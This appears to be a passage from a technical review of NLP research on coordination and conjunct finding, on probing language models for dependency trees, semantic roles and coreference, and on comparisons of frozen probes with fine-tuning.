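Ishimaru and colleagues want to find conjuncts to detect mistakes in machine-translated patents, where a translation may join different phrases than the original does. Kolluru and colleagues measured how finding conjuncts benefits information extraction. A sentence that lists several symptoms of a disease should produce one triple for each symptom, but extraction systems often return a single triple with the whole list as its object, or leave out part of the list. OpenIE6 uses the predicted conjuncts to split such a sentence into simple ones, each with one conjunct in place of the coordination, and then extracts triples from each.

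The benefit depends on how researchers score it. These are F1 scores for the same extractor under four scoring methods:

| Scoring method | Without conjunct finder | With conjunct finder |
|---|---|---|
| CaRB | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| CaRB, one-to-one matching | 42.8 | 46.4 |
| OIE16 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
| Wire57 | 36.8 | 40.0 |

The first method lets one extracted triple match several reference triples when it calculates recall, so one long triple can get credit for a whole list. Kolluru and colleagues attribute the drop to this rule. Two of them also judged the extractions from 100 sentences with coordination, without knowing which system had produced them. The conjunct finder raised the number of correct triples from 131 to 222, and precision barely changed (77.9% and 78.8%). It also slowed the system from 142 sentences per second to 32.

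Adding a less accurate conjunct finder, Teranishi and colleagues' system (F1 of 75.5), slightly lowered the extractor's score on Wire57, from 36.8 to 36.5. This is probably because wrong splits create false or ungrammatical sentences, which can cancel out the gains from correct splits. If so, a finder as weak as the frozen linear probe would probably make extraction worse.

Some tasks require more than correct conjunct boundaries. Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020), in *CONJNLI*, built a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took Wikipedia sentences with coordinations, used a parser to find the conjuncts, and removed, added or replaced one to make a second sentence. After ungrammatical results were removed, two experts labelled the pairs, and the test keeps the 1,623 on which they agreed.

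RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the large general inference dataset MNLI, got about 87.5% right on MNLI's development data but only 65.5% on the new test set. Always answering "neither" would have scored 46.7%. Further training on 15,000 automatically labelled examples of the same kind, mixed with MNLI examples, raised the score to 67.9%.

RoBERTa largely ignored which coordinator a sentence used. In 100 examples with "and", Saha and colleagues changed the word to "either ... or", which changes the correct answer. For example, if someone is a Worcester resident and a party member, it follows that they are a party member, but this does not follow if they are either one or the other. RoBERTa gave the same answer after the change in all 100 examples.

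Removing a conjunct can have different effects even when the coordinator is the same. If an album's running time is "9 minutes and 9 seconds", then "9 minutes" is false, even though the conjuncts are as easy to identify as any others. About a third of the development examples depend on such exceptions to the logical meaning of "and", "or" and "but". RoBERTa got 58% of these right, compared with 68% of the others. A system that split every coordination into separate statements would also make mistakes on such examples.

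Saha and colleagues did not give any model the conjunct boundaries, so their results don't show how much finding the conjuncts would help with inference. A conjunct finder could supply the two phrases in "9 minutes and 9 seconds", but the inference model would still have to work out that they describe a single length of time.

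## Dependency trees in current language models: what probes recover and what they miss

The *conj* links in a dependency tree join the main words of conjuncts. Researchers have probed frozen language models of up to 27 billion parameters for these trees. The probes recover most of the links in ordinary text but miss many of the long ones. A missed link is only weak evidence that the model gets the grammar wrong.

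### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the whole tree at once, in the distances between a sentence's vectors. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. The probe is a grid of weights B that turns each embedding h into a shorter vector, Bh. Its estimate of the distance between words i and j is

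d_B(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to make these estimates match the distances in hand-corrected trees. For a sentence of n words, the error is

(1/n²) Σ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)|

where d_T is the true distance and the sum covers all pairs. To draw a tree, a program links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The result is called a minimum spanning tree.

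In "Dogs often chase cats", the other three words all depend on "chase". Suppose a probe gives these distances:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| often, chase | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dogs, chase | 1 | 1.1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1.2 |
| Dogs, often | 2 | 1.3 |
| often, cats | 2 | 1.9 |
| Dogs, cats | 2 | 2.4 |

The program links the pairs in the top three rows and stops, because all the words are then connected. The tree is correct even though the estimate for "Dogs" and "often" is poor. If that estimate were 1.0 and the one for "Dogs" and "chase" were 1.4, the program would link "Dogs" to "often" and get two of the three links right. The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), would then be 67%. UUAS ignores which word in a link is the head and what kind of link it is.

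The probe uses squared distances because they can fit any tree exactly. If Bh is (0, 0, 0) for "chase" and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the other three words, each of those three is at a squared distance of 1 from "chase" and 2 from the other two, as in the tree. Ordinary distances cannot fit this tree, because two words that are each 1 away from "chase" are 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three words cannot all be opposite one another. Hewitt reports in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

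The same introduction gives a reason a language model might learn such trees. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four. A model that represents this structure can better predict how the story continues.

Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. According to Oliver's Notes, a website of study notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links in the Penn Treebank test set from BERT-base and 82.5% from BERT-large. A test sentence has about 20 links, excluding punctuation, so the BERT-large probe misses three or four per sentence. This is a harder test than the word-pair task of Liu and colleagues, because the probe must pick out the true links from all the word pairs in the sentence.

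The map B is linear, but the distance includes products of numbers from two vectors, so the structural probe resembles Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe more than a linear probe on one word.

### How much of the success is nearness?

Many dependency links join neighbouring words, so a probe could do fairly well by linking nearby words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined this using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They trained structural probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They also trained polar probes, which measure the same distances but also use the direction from one word's vector to the other's to identify the head and the type of link.

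On the treebank's test sentences, both probes became less accurate as the linked words got farther apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did about as well as the model's raw vectors without a trained B. The predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy, which fits Arps and colleagues' finding that probes for constituency trees still work fairly well on nonsense sentences.

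Natural sentences mix these factors, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 artificial ones and measured how often the probes linked a subject to its verb.

| Structure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Accuracy about 40 points lower at a distance of three words |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Mostly wrong trees, even with one phrase |
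| Clauses inside clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Inner links, which are shorter, recovered best |
| Clauses at the end | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Links in the middle recovered worst |

The sentences with adverbs isolate the effect of distance, because they contain no second noun that the probe could mistake for the subject. The sentences with nested clauses show that depth matters too. Their innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") are always adjacent, but the probes recovered the link less often when more clauses surrounded it. On these adjacent pairs, the raw vectors did as well as the trained probes.

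The failure on prepositional phrases is the most surprising, since the sentences are simple. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tends to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree over six words has exactly five links, so each false link replaces a true one, often the link between "by" and "cat". The polar probe made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, probably because the verb's form then fits both. It also made more mistakes when the verb's form was ungrammatical. BERT-large, which is bidirectional, was somewhat less prone to this failure.

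The distance between words in a sentence explains only part of the probes' success. On ordinary text, the probes did much better than a baseline that used only word positions, and better than the raw vectors.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the failures. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which may bias the probe. The models may encode trees in a non-linear form, or may not encode them completely. The experiments do not separate these causes, but training a probe on sentences with more long links would test the first.

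The same bias toward nearby nouns would make conjuncts hard to recover. In "the chairman of the bank and his lawyer", a structural probe would tend to link "lawyer" to "bank" rather than "chairman", much as it links "moves" to "cat" in the sentence about the mouse.

### Which kinds of link are hardest

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type of link in the Penn Treebank separately. They probed five models, including BERT-base, ModernBERT and the 6-billion-parameter causal model GPT-J. The *conj* links scored in the lower part of the middle range. Links to passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", scored among the best. Links to adverbial clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", scored among the worst. These two types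 are about equally common in the treebank, so frequency does not explain the difference.

Two properties of a link type explain most of the variation. One is the distance between the linked words, including how much that distance varies. The other is how varied the heads are, which Vigneaux and colleagues measure with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ Z(x, y) p(y)

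Here p(x) is the share of the links whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the static vectors of head words x and y. If a link type has two equally common heads, H is 1 bit when the heads are unrelated and 0 when they are interchangeable.

A regression on distance, the spread of distances and head variety explained 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores across 42 link types. Scores were lower for link types with longer distances and more varied heads. Long distances are a particular problem for *conj*, where about one in ten links spans 13 words or more. By comparison, 90% of the links between verbs and their direct objects span four words or fewer.

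Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that language models represent syntax less abstractly than a grammar does, because recovery depends on which words take part. Their conclusion is plausible, but the probe may also be responsible. A single B has to fit every type of link, and varied heads could make that harder even if the model represented the relation well.

Larger models did not do better in this comparison. BERT-base had the highest overall score, three points above GPT-J, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. GPT-2, a small causal model, reached 77.6% on the development data. Causal models are less disadvantaged here than on supertags because the probe also receives the later word's vector, which can contain information from the earlier word.

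A score based on annotated trees can also understate the grammar in a model's vectors. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, probed 13 causal models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

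In each sentence, the second subject ("him" or "he") is one link away from the last verb. A probe that had learned only tree distances should therefore predict the same distance between them in all three. Instead, in all 13 models and at most layers, the probes put the two words farther apart after "expect" than after "see", and closer together after "think". The intervening "to" could explain the larger distance after "expect", but not the smaller one after "think", because the two words are adjacent after both "think" and "see".

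Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units that some linguists believe the mind uses to build clauses. Another possible explanation is agreement between "he" and a verb in the past tense. To test this, they replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb with one from a verb of the other type, leaving the words of the sentence unchanged. The distance between subject and verb changed as predicted in both directions in 10 of the 13 models. The evidence for phases is therefore good but not uniform, and the effects are small, about 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of two to three.

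### Probe scores and grammatical choices

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested whether a high probe score predicts that a model handles grammar well. It covered 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters: 21 causal models, seven encoders such as RoBERTa, and four encoder-decoder models. It tested their grammar on BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

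For each model, the study trained three syntactic probes on automatic parses of the Penn Treebank. The first was the structural probe, and the second was an orthogonal version of it that limits the matrix B to rotating the vectors and rescaling their dimensions. The third, a head-word probe, chooses each word's head from the other words in the sentence.

The study also trained a control to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This task has little to do with sentence structure, but it depends on the general quality of the model's vectors, and better vectors could raise both the probe scores and the BLiMP scores. The study ran the control on the layers where the structural and head-word probes had worked best.

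The correlations below follow from the study's regression results. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

| Probe | Correlation with BLiMP accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Head-word | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.38 | 0.03 |

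None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy, but one of the controls did. With only 32 models, a true correlation for the structural probe anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6 would fit the data, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. It does show that the probe's score is a poor predictor of a given model's accuracy.

Results for individual areas of grammar were hardly better. The structural probes significantly predicted only one of the 13 areas, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. The control predicted a different area, irregular word forms, about as well, so the study treats the match for "herself" as probably spurious.

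The study also looked at single links, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". The model might need to represent this link to make the verb agree with its subject. The researchers checked whether the structural probe found such a link and whether the model got the corresponding pair right. In three of four difficult sets, the two results disagreed for 40% to 60% of the pairs in most models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

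This may be partly because the probe and the model's choice depend on different vectors. A causal model must choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" using the vector for "vase", before it has computed one for the verb. The vector for "vase" could encode that the subject is plural even if the vectors for "prints" and "aggravate" are too far apart for the probe to link them.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* covers only English, and its three probes do not represent all possible designs. It also includes no interventions, which would test whether changing a model's vectors changes its choices. The paper argues that failure in English suggests failure in other languages, and that there was no clear correlation for an intervention to explain.

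A probe's failure therefore doesn't reliably show that the model lacks the information. The linear probe's F1 of 48 for conjuncts on BERT-large is good evidence that a simple tagger on those vectors will work badly, but much weaker evidence that BERT handles coordination badly. There is more direct evidence of that kind of failure in recurrent networks, which assigned higher probability to the wrong verbs after "the door and the window."

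### When task training lowers a probe's score

Training a model on a task can also make syntax harder to probe, even when the training uses syntactic labels. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They then froze it and trained a new linear probe to predict the type of link between each word and its head, but not which word is the head.

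The baseline model learned only from the sentiment labels. A "syntax-only" version also received the type of each word's link, but only in the pooling layer, which combines a review's word vectors into a single vector. During training, the weight of each word in this combination was

a = softmax(Wh + b_r)

where b_r is a number that the model learns for link type r. The link types came from an automatic parser, and the model did not receive them at test time. A "contrastive-only" version had no such input. Instead, its training pulled together the vectors of words with the same link type and pushed apart those with different types. It did the same for words from reviews with the same or different sentiment.

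The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent on 3,042 words from English reviews.

| Link type | Baseline | Syntax-only | Contrastive-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") | 80.4 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Subject | 68.5 | 36.8 | 92.0 |
| Copula ("is" in "is clean") | 28.3 | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Negation ("not") | 7.9 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| All words | 46.2 | 29.8 | 91.7 |

Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez attribute the syntax-only result to a shortcut. Because the pooling layer already had the link types, the encoder could do its task without keeping them in its vectors, and sentiment training partly erased what it had learned about them in pretraining. The model still did slightly better than the baseline on sentiment, its main task, with an F1 of 77.4 against 76.5.

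The shortcut explains why the labels did not improve the encoder's vectors. It does not fully explain why the probe did worse on the encoder than on the baseline, which also had no direct reason to keep link types. The baseline may have needed some of this information to determine which words mattered. It also took a plain average of its word vectors, while the encoder combined them differently. The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

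The low scores also seem to reflect more than lost syntax, since sentiment training apparently made even common words hard to identify from the vectors. Negation links nearly always involve a few words such as "not", so a probe that could recognise those words should get most of the links right, but the probe on the baseline got 7.9%. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez did not probe the encoder before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much it lost.

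The encoder that Liu and colleagues trained only to find conjuncts had likewise lost information that its task did not reward. The contrastive-only model's high scores fit the same pattern, because its training rewarded the distinctions the probe later had to make.

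## Semantic roles and coreference: frozen probes against fine-tuning

Dependency trees describe how words attach to one another, while semantic roles describe who did what to whom. "Mary pushed John" and "John was pushed by Mary" have different subjects, but in both Mary pushes and John is pushed. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Disney" and "it" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand".

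Frozen embeddings help with both semantic roles and coreference. But in the most direct comparison with fine-tuning on semantic roles, a frozen probe recovered about half of the fine-tuned model's gain, and much less in a stricter version of the test.

### Coreference on balanced pairs

Liu and colleagues trained their two-word linear probe to predict whether the words refer to the same entity. For each true pair, they made a false one by replacing the earlier word with a random earlier word from another entity, so random guessing again gives 50% accuracy.

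| Frozen vectors | Layer 0 | Best contextual layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | | 72.96 (only layer) | |
| ELMo | 72.89 | 71.33 (layer 1) | 68.46 |
| OpenAI transformer | 72.58 | 76.05 (layer 5) | 70.44 |
| BERT-base | 74.93 | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 |
| BERT-large | 73.75 | 81.14 (layer 21) | 79.35 |

GloVe probably does so well because many coreferent words are identical or obviously related, like "Disney" and "Disney" or "he" and "his". The elementwise product in the probe's input makes such matches easy to find. If the probe weights every number in the product equally, the weighted sum is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors, which is usually high when the words are the same.

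ELMo's context added almost nothing on coreference. The score falls from layer to layer, and a weighted average of all the layers reaches only 73.24, 0.3 points above GloVe. One likely reason is that context blurs the word identity that the probe uses for matching, without adding much about which entity a word refers to. ELMo was also trained on news with the sentences in shuffled order, so its training never required linking a pronoun such as "she" to someone mentioned in the previous sentence.

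The OpenAI transformer and BERT, which were trained on running text, both beat ELMo, although the OpenAI model trails ELMo on most tasks. As with dependency trees, being causal is less of a handicap when the probe receives both words' vectors. The transformer version of ELMo was trained on the same shuffled news as the original, and its best single layer scores 73.03. This is only weak evidence that the training text explains the difference, because a mix of that model's layers reaches 75.52, within a point of the same mix for the OpenAI transformer.

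On coreference, BERT-large scores between 73 and 76 at every layer up to the seventeenth, then rises to 80.47 by layer 19. A mix of all its layers scores 81.16. BERT-base trained on the same text but shows no such jump, so the larger network's extra capacity seems to matter. The late layers of BERT-large apparently add information about which earlier mention a word refers to. That would help the model fill in a blank where "he" or "she" belongs.

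BERT-large removes only 30% of GloVe's errors on coreference, compared with 60% on the same kind of balanced test for dependency links in the Penn Treebank. Liu and colleagues concluded, as they had for names, that the encoders capture little transferable information, and they suggested adding explicit representations of entities. But they did not try a larger readout on this task, and a larger readout changes the result for ELMo.

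### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing, a design that treats many tasks as labelling one or two given spans of words. For the roles in "Mary pushed John", the first span might be "pushed" and the second "John", and the correct label is ARG1, the usual code for the person or thing acted on. (ARG0 is the one who acts.) The probe shrinks each word's frozen vector to 256 numbers, takes a weighted average of the vectors inside each span, and computes

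P(label) = σ(W · MLP([r1, r2]) + b)

where r1 and r2 are the two averages and σ squeezes each score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each label gets its own probability, so a pair can have several labels.

The probe is an MLP with learned averaging and is considerably stronger than the linear probe of Liu and colleagues. But it receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. It also doesn't have to find the spans, so its scores are not comparable with those of full role-labelling or coreference systems.

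The baseline is the same probe on the encoder's own input vectors, before any context. The scores are F1.

| Task | ELMo: without / with context | Gain | BERT-large: without / with context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming constituents | 69.1 / 84.6 | 15.4 | 69.0 / 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Naming dependency links | 80.4 / 93.9 | 13.6 | 80.2 / 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Core roles (who, to whom) | 73.6 / 92.6 | 19.0 | 76.3 / 94.6 | 18.3 |
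| Other roles (cause, purpose) | 75.4 / 84.1 | 8.8 | 76.9 / 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Coreference | 75.3 / 84.0 | 8.7 | 75.7 / 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles, news text | 80.1 / 84.8 | 4.7 | 79.6 / 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles, web text | 82.1 / 83.1 | 1.0 | 81.6 / 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Hard pronouns | 54.3 / 53.5 | −0.8 | 53.0 / 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.7 / 77.8 | 22.1 | 56.2 / 82.4 | 26.2 |

Proto-roles are properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of the event or changed state. The hard pronouns come from sentences like "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where "they" could grammatically refer to either group.

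The study concludes that contextual embeddings improve on the baseline mostly in syntax, and less in semantics. The results for ELMo largely fit this. Core roles are semantic, but they depend closely on grammar, since the subject of an active verb is usually the one who acts. Cause and purpose depend less on grammar, and context helps about half as much with them as with core roles.

Relations between nouns are an exception, with the largest gain of all. The researchers attribute this gain partly to words that give away the relation. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the word "caused" nearly determines the answer, but the baseline cannot use it because it lies outside both spans. Giving the baseline an unordered list of the sentence's words closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo.

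For BERT-large, coreference no longer fits the conclusion either. Context closes 65% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with 58% for constituents. The hard pronouns remain difficult, though BERT-large's score of 61.4 on them has a margin of error of about six points, and individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

ELMo's context adds 8.7 points on coreference with the MLP probe and almost nothing with the linear probe. The two experiments also differ in their false pairs, their measure and their use of whole spans, so the MLP may not be the only reason for the difference. But the result suggests that ELMo's vectors contain information about coreference that a weighted sum over two words cannot extract.

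To test how far the useful context reaches, the researchers also added a small convolutional layer to the context-free probe, which let it combine each word's vector with those of the two words on either side. Trained on the task, this layer closed 79% of the average gap between the context-free probe and ELMo. It matched ELMo on naming constituents but fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and the non-core roles, so ELMo's smaller gains on these tasks come mostly from distant words. ELMo with random weights above its input layer also beat the context-free probe, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement.

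### Semantic roles with and without fine-tuning

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) compared a frozen probe with full fine-tuning of the same models. They trained four causal transformers from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset in which semantic roles are written as questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" asks for the agent, "the dog".

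The model's input is the question, a separator and then the sentence, so the vector for each word of the sentence can depend on the question. Two weighted sums of that vector's entries score the word as the start and as the end of the answer. F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one.

There were three versions of each model. One had random weights in its transformer layers, one had frozen pretrained layers, and one fine-tuned everything.

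| Transformer weights | Random layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The last column is the normalised emergence score:

E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random)

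The largest model scores 18.6/39.7, or 0.47, where 1 means the frozen probe did as well as fine-tuning and 0 means it did no better than with random layers.

The frozen probe improves with scale, but it recovers a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's gain. Pretraining adds 12 points over random layers in the smallest model and 19 in the largest, while fine-tuning adds a further 8 points in the smallest and 21 in the largest. The largest model was still improving when its pretraining stopped, and it was trained on far less text per weight than is usually recommended, so better-trained models of this size might recover more. None of the three versions trains a whole model from random weights on the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fine-tuned score depends on pretraining.

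The "frozen" setting still trains the token embeddings, the table of input vectors with one entry for each item in the model's vocabulary. These make up about 23 million of the 80.5 million weights in the largest model and about nine tenths of the weights in the smallest. Training them also changes what every frozen layer computes.

Griffiths and Musolesi kept the embeddings trainable because the separator never had that function in pretraining, so a fully frozen model could not interpret the input. They argue that roles must still come from the frozen layers, because a word's input vector is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". Word-order information must indeed come from those layers, but training the embeddings could still make the layers more useful for the task than they were after pretraining.

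Their own stricter test suggests that this effect is large. They froze every embedding except the separator's:

| Transformer weights | Random layers | Pretrained layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.4 | 23.9 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 27.4 | 27.9 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 27.8 | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 28.0 | 31.6 | 3.6 |

The differences are statistically significant only for the two larger models. For the largest model, the advantage of pretrained layers shrinks from 18.6 points to 3.6. By the emergence formula, the frozen probe would then recover about a tenth of the fine-tuned gain instead of almost half. This estimate may be too low, since the model has to learn the whole input format through a single trainable vector. Before any training on roles, separate probes on each layer also scored about ten F1 points higher on the transformer layers than on the input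 embeddings. Some of that difference could come from the architecture, as it did in the random version of ELMo.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, tested semantic role labelling in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They gave it descriptions of each verb's roles and let it correct its own answers. On the CoNLL 2012 data, with the verbs already marked, it scored an F1 of 18.91 before fine-tuning and 88.12 after. Their table calls the model "frozen" before fine-tuning, but they prompted it to write out the labels and trained no probe on its vectors. The low score therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to follow the dataset's labelling rules from a prompt. ChatGPT reached 82.80 in earlier work that put similar solved examples in the prompt. These figures aren't comparable with the QA-SRL scores because an argument counts as correct only if its boundaries and role both match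 exactly.

### Subject, verb and object from a single vector

Linear probes look far more successful in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026). Its 29,645 sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five verbs. Separate probes, trained on 80% of the sentences, predicted the subject, verb and object from one vector for the whole sentence.

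The probes were 96.5% to 100% accurate on three sentence-embedding models. They also did well on three causal language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, where they took the vector for the full stop as input.

Zhang and McCoy explain this with tensor products, a way of storing which word fills which slot. Each word has a vector f, each slot has a vector r, and the sentence is the sum of f ⊗ r over its slots. Here f ⊗ r is the grid of every number in f times every number in r. Suppose "actor" is (1, 0) and "chef" is (0, 1), and the subject and object slots are also (1, 0) and (0, 1):

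| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | Sum of f ⊗ r |
|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| The chef will see the actor | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Unlike a plain sum, the grid distinguishes the two sentences, and a linear probe can read the subject's vector directly from its first column. Zhang and McCoy fitted one such structure to each model and calculated the probes' weights from it, without training the probes. These probes were 89.6% to 100% accurate on the sentence embeddings, so the structure describes well how the models encode these sentences.

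The task is still much easier than semantic role labelling, for several reasons:

- The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so a vector that records which word came where is enough. No passive sentence separates the subject from the one who acts.
- The probe chooses from 77 known nouns or five verbs. In QA-SRL, it has to find the start and end of a phrase that may not occur in the training data.
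- Each sentence has one verb and two participants, with no times, places or causes to tell apart.
- The test sentences are new combinations of words that the probe has already seen in the same positions.

A second experiment in the study comes closer to semantic roles. The language models had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which requires identifying who acts in the active sentence and naming them in the passive one. Replacing a model's internal vectors with those from a sentence about an actor could change its answer to "actor". Vectors calculated from the fitted structure had almost exactly the same effect, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three models. The models therefore seem to use this information, at least in sentences this simple.

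Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found little evidence of semantic roles in any subset of the hidden units of four language models. But some attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, captured roles reliably and independently of syntax. These results may be compatible with Zhang and McCoy's, because their fixed sentences cannot separate a role from a grammatical position. If roles are clearer in the connections between words than in the words' vectors, a linear probe on one vector would miss much of what the model computes about roles.
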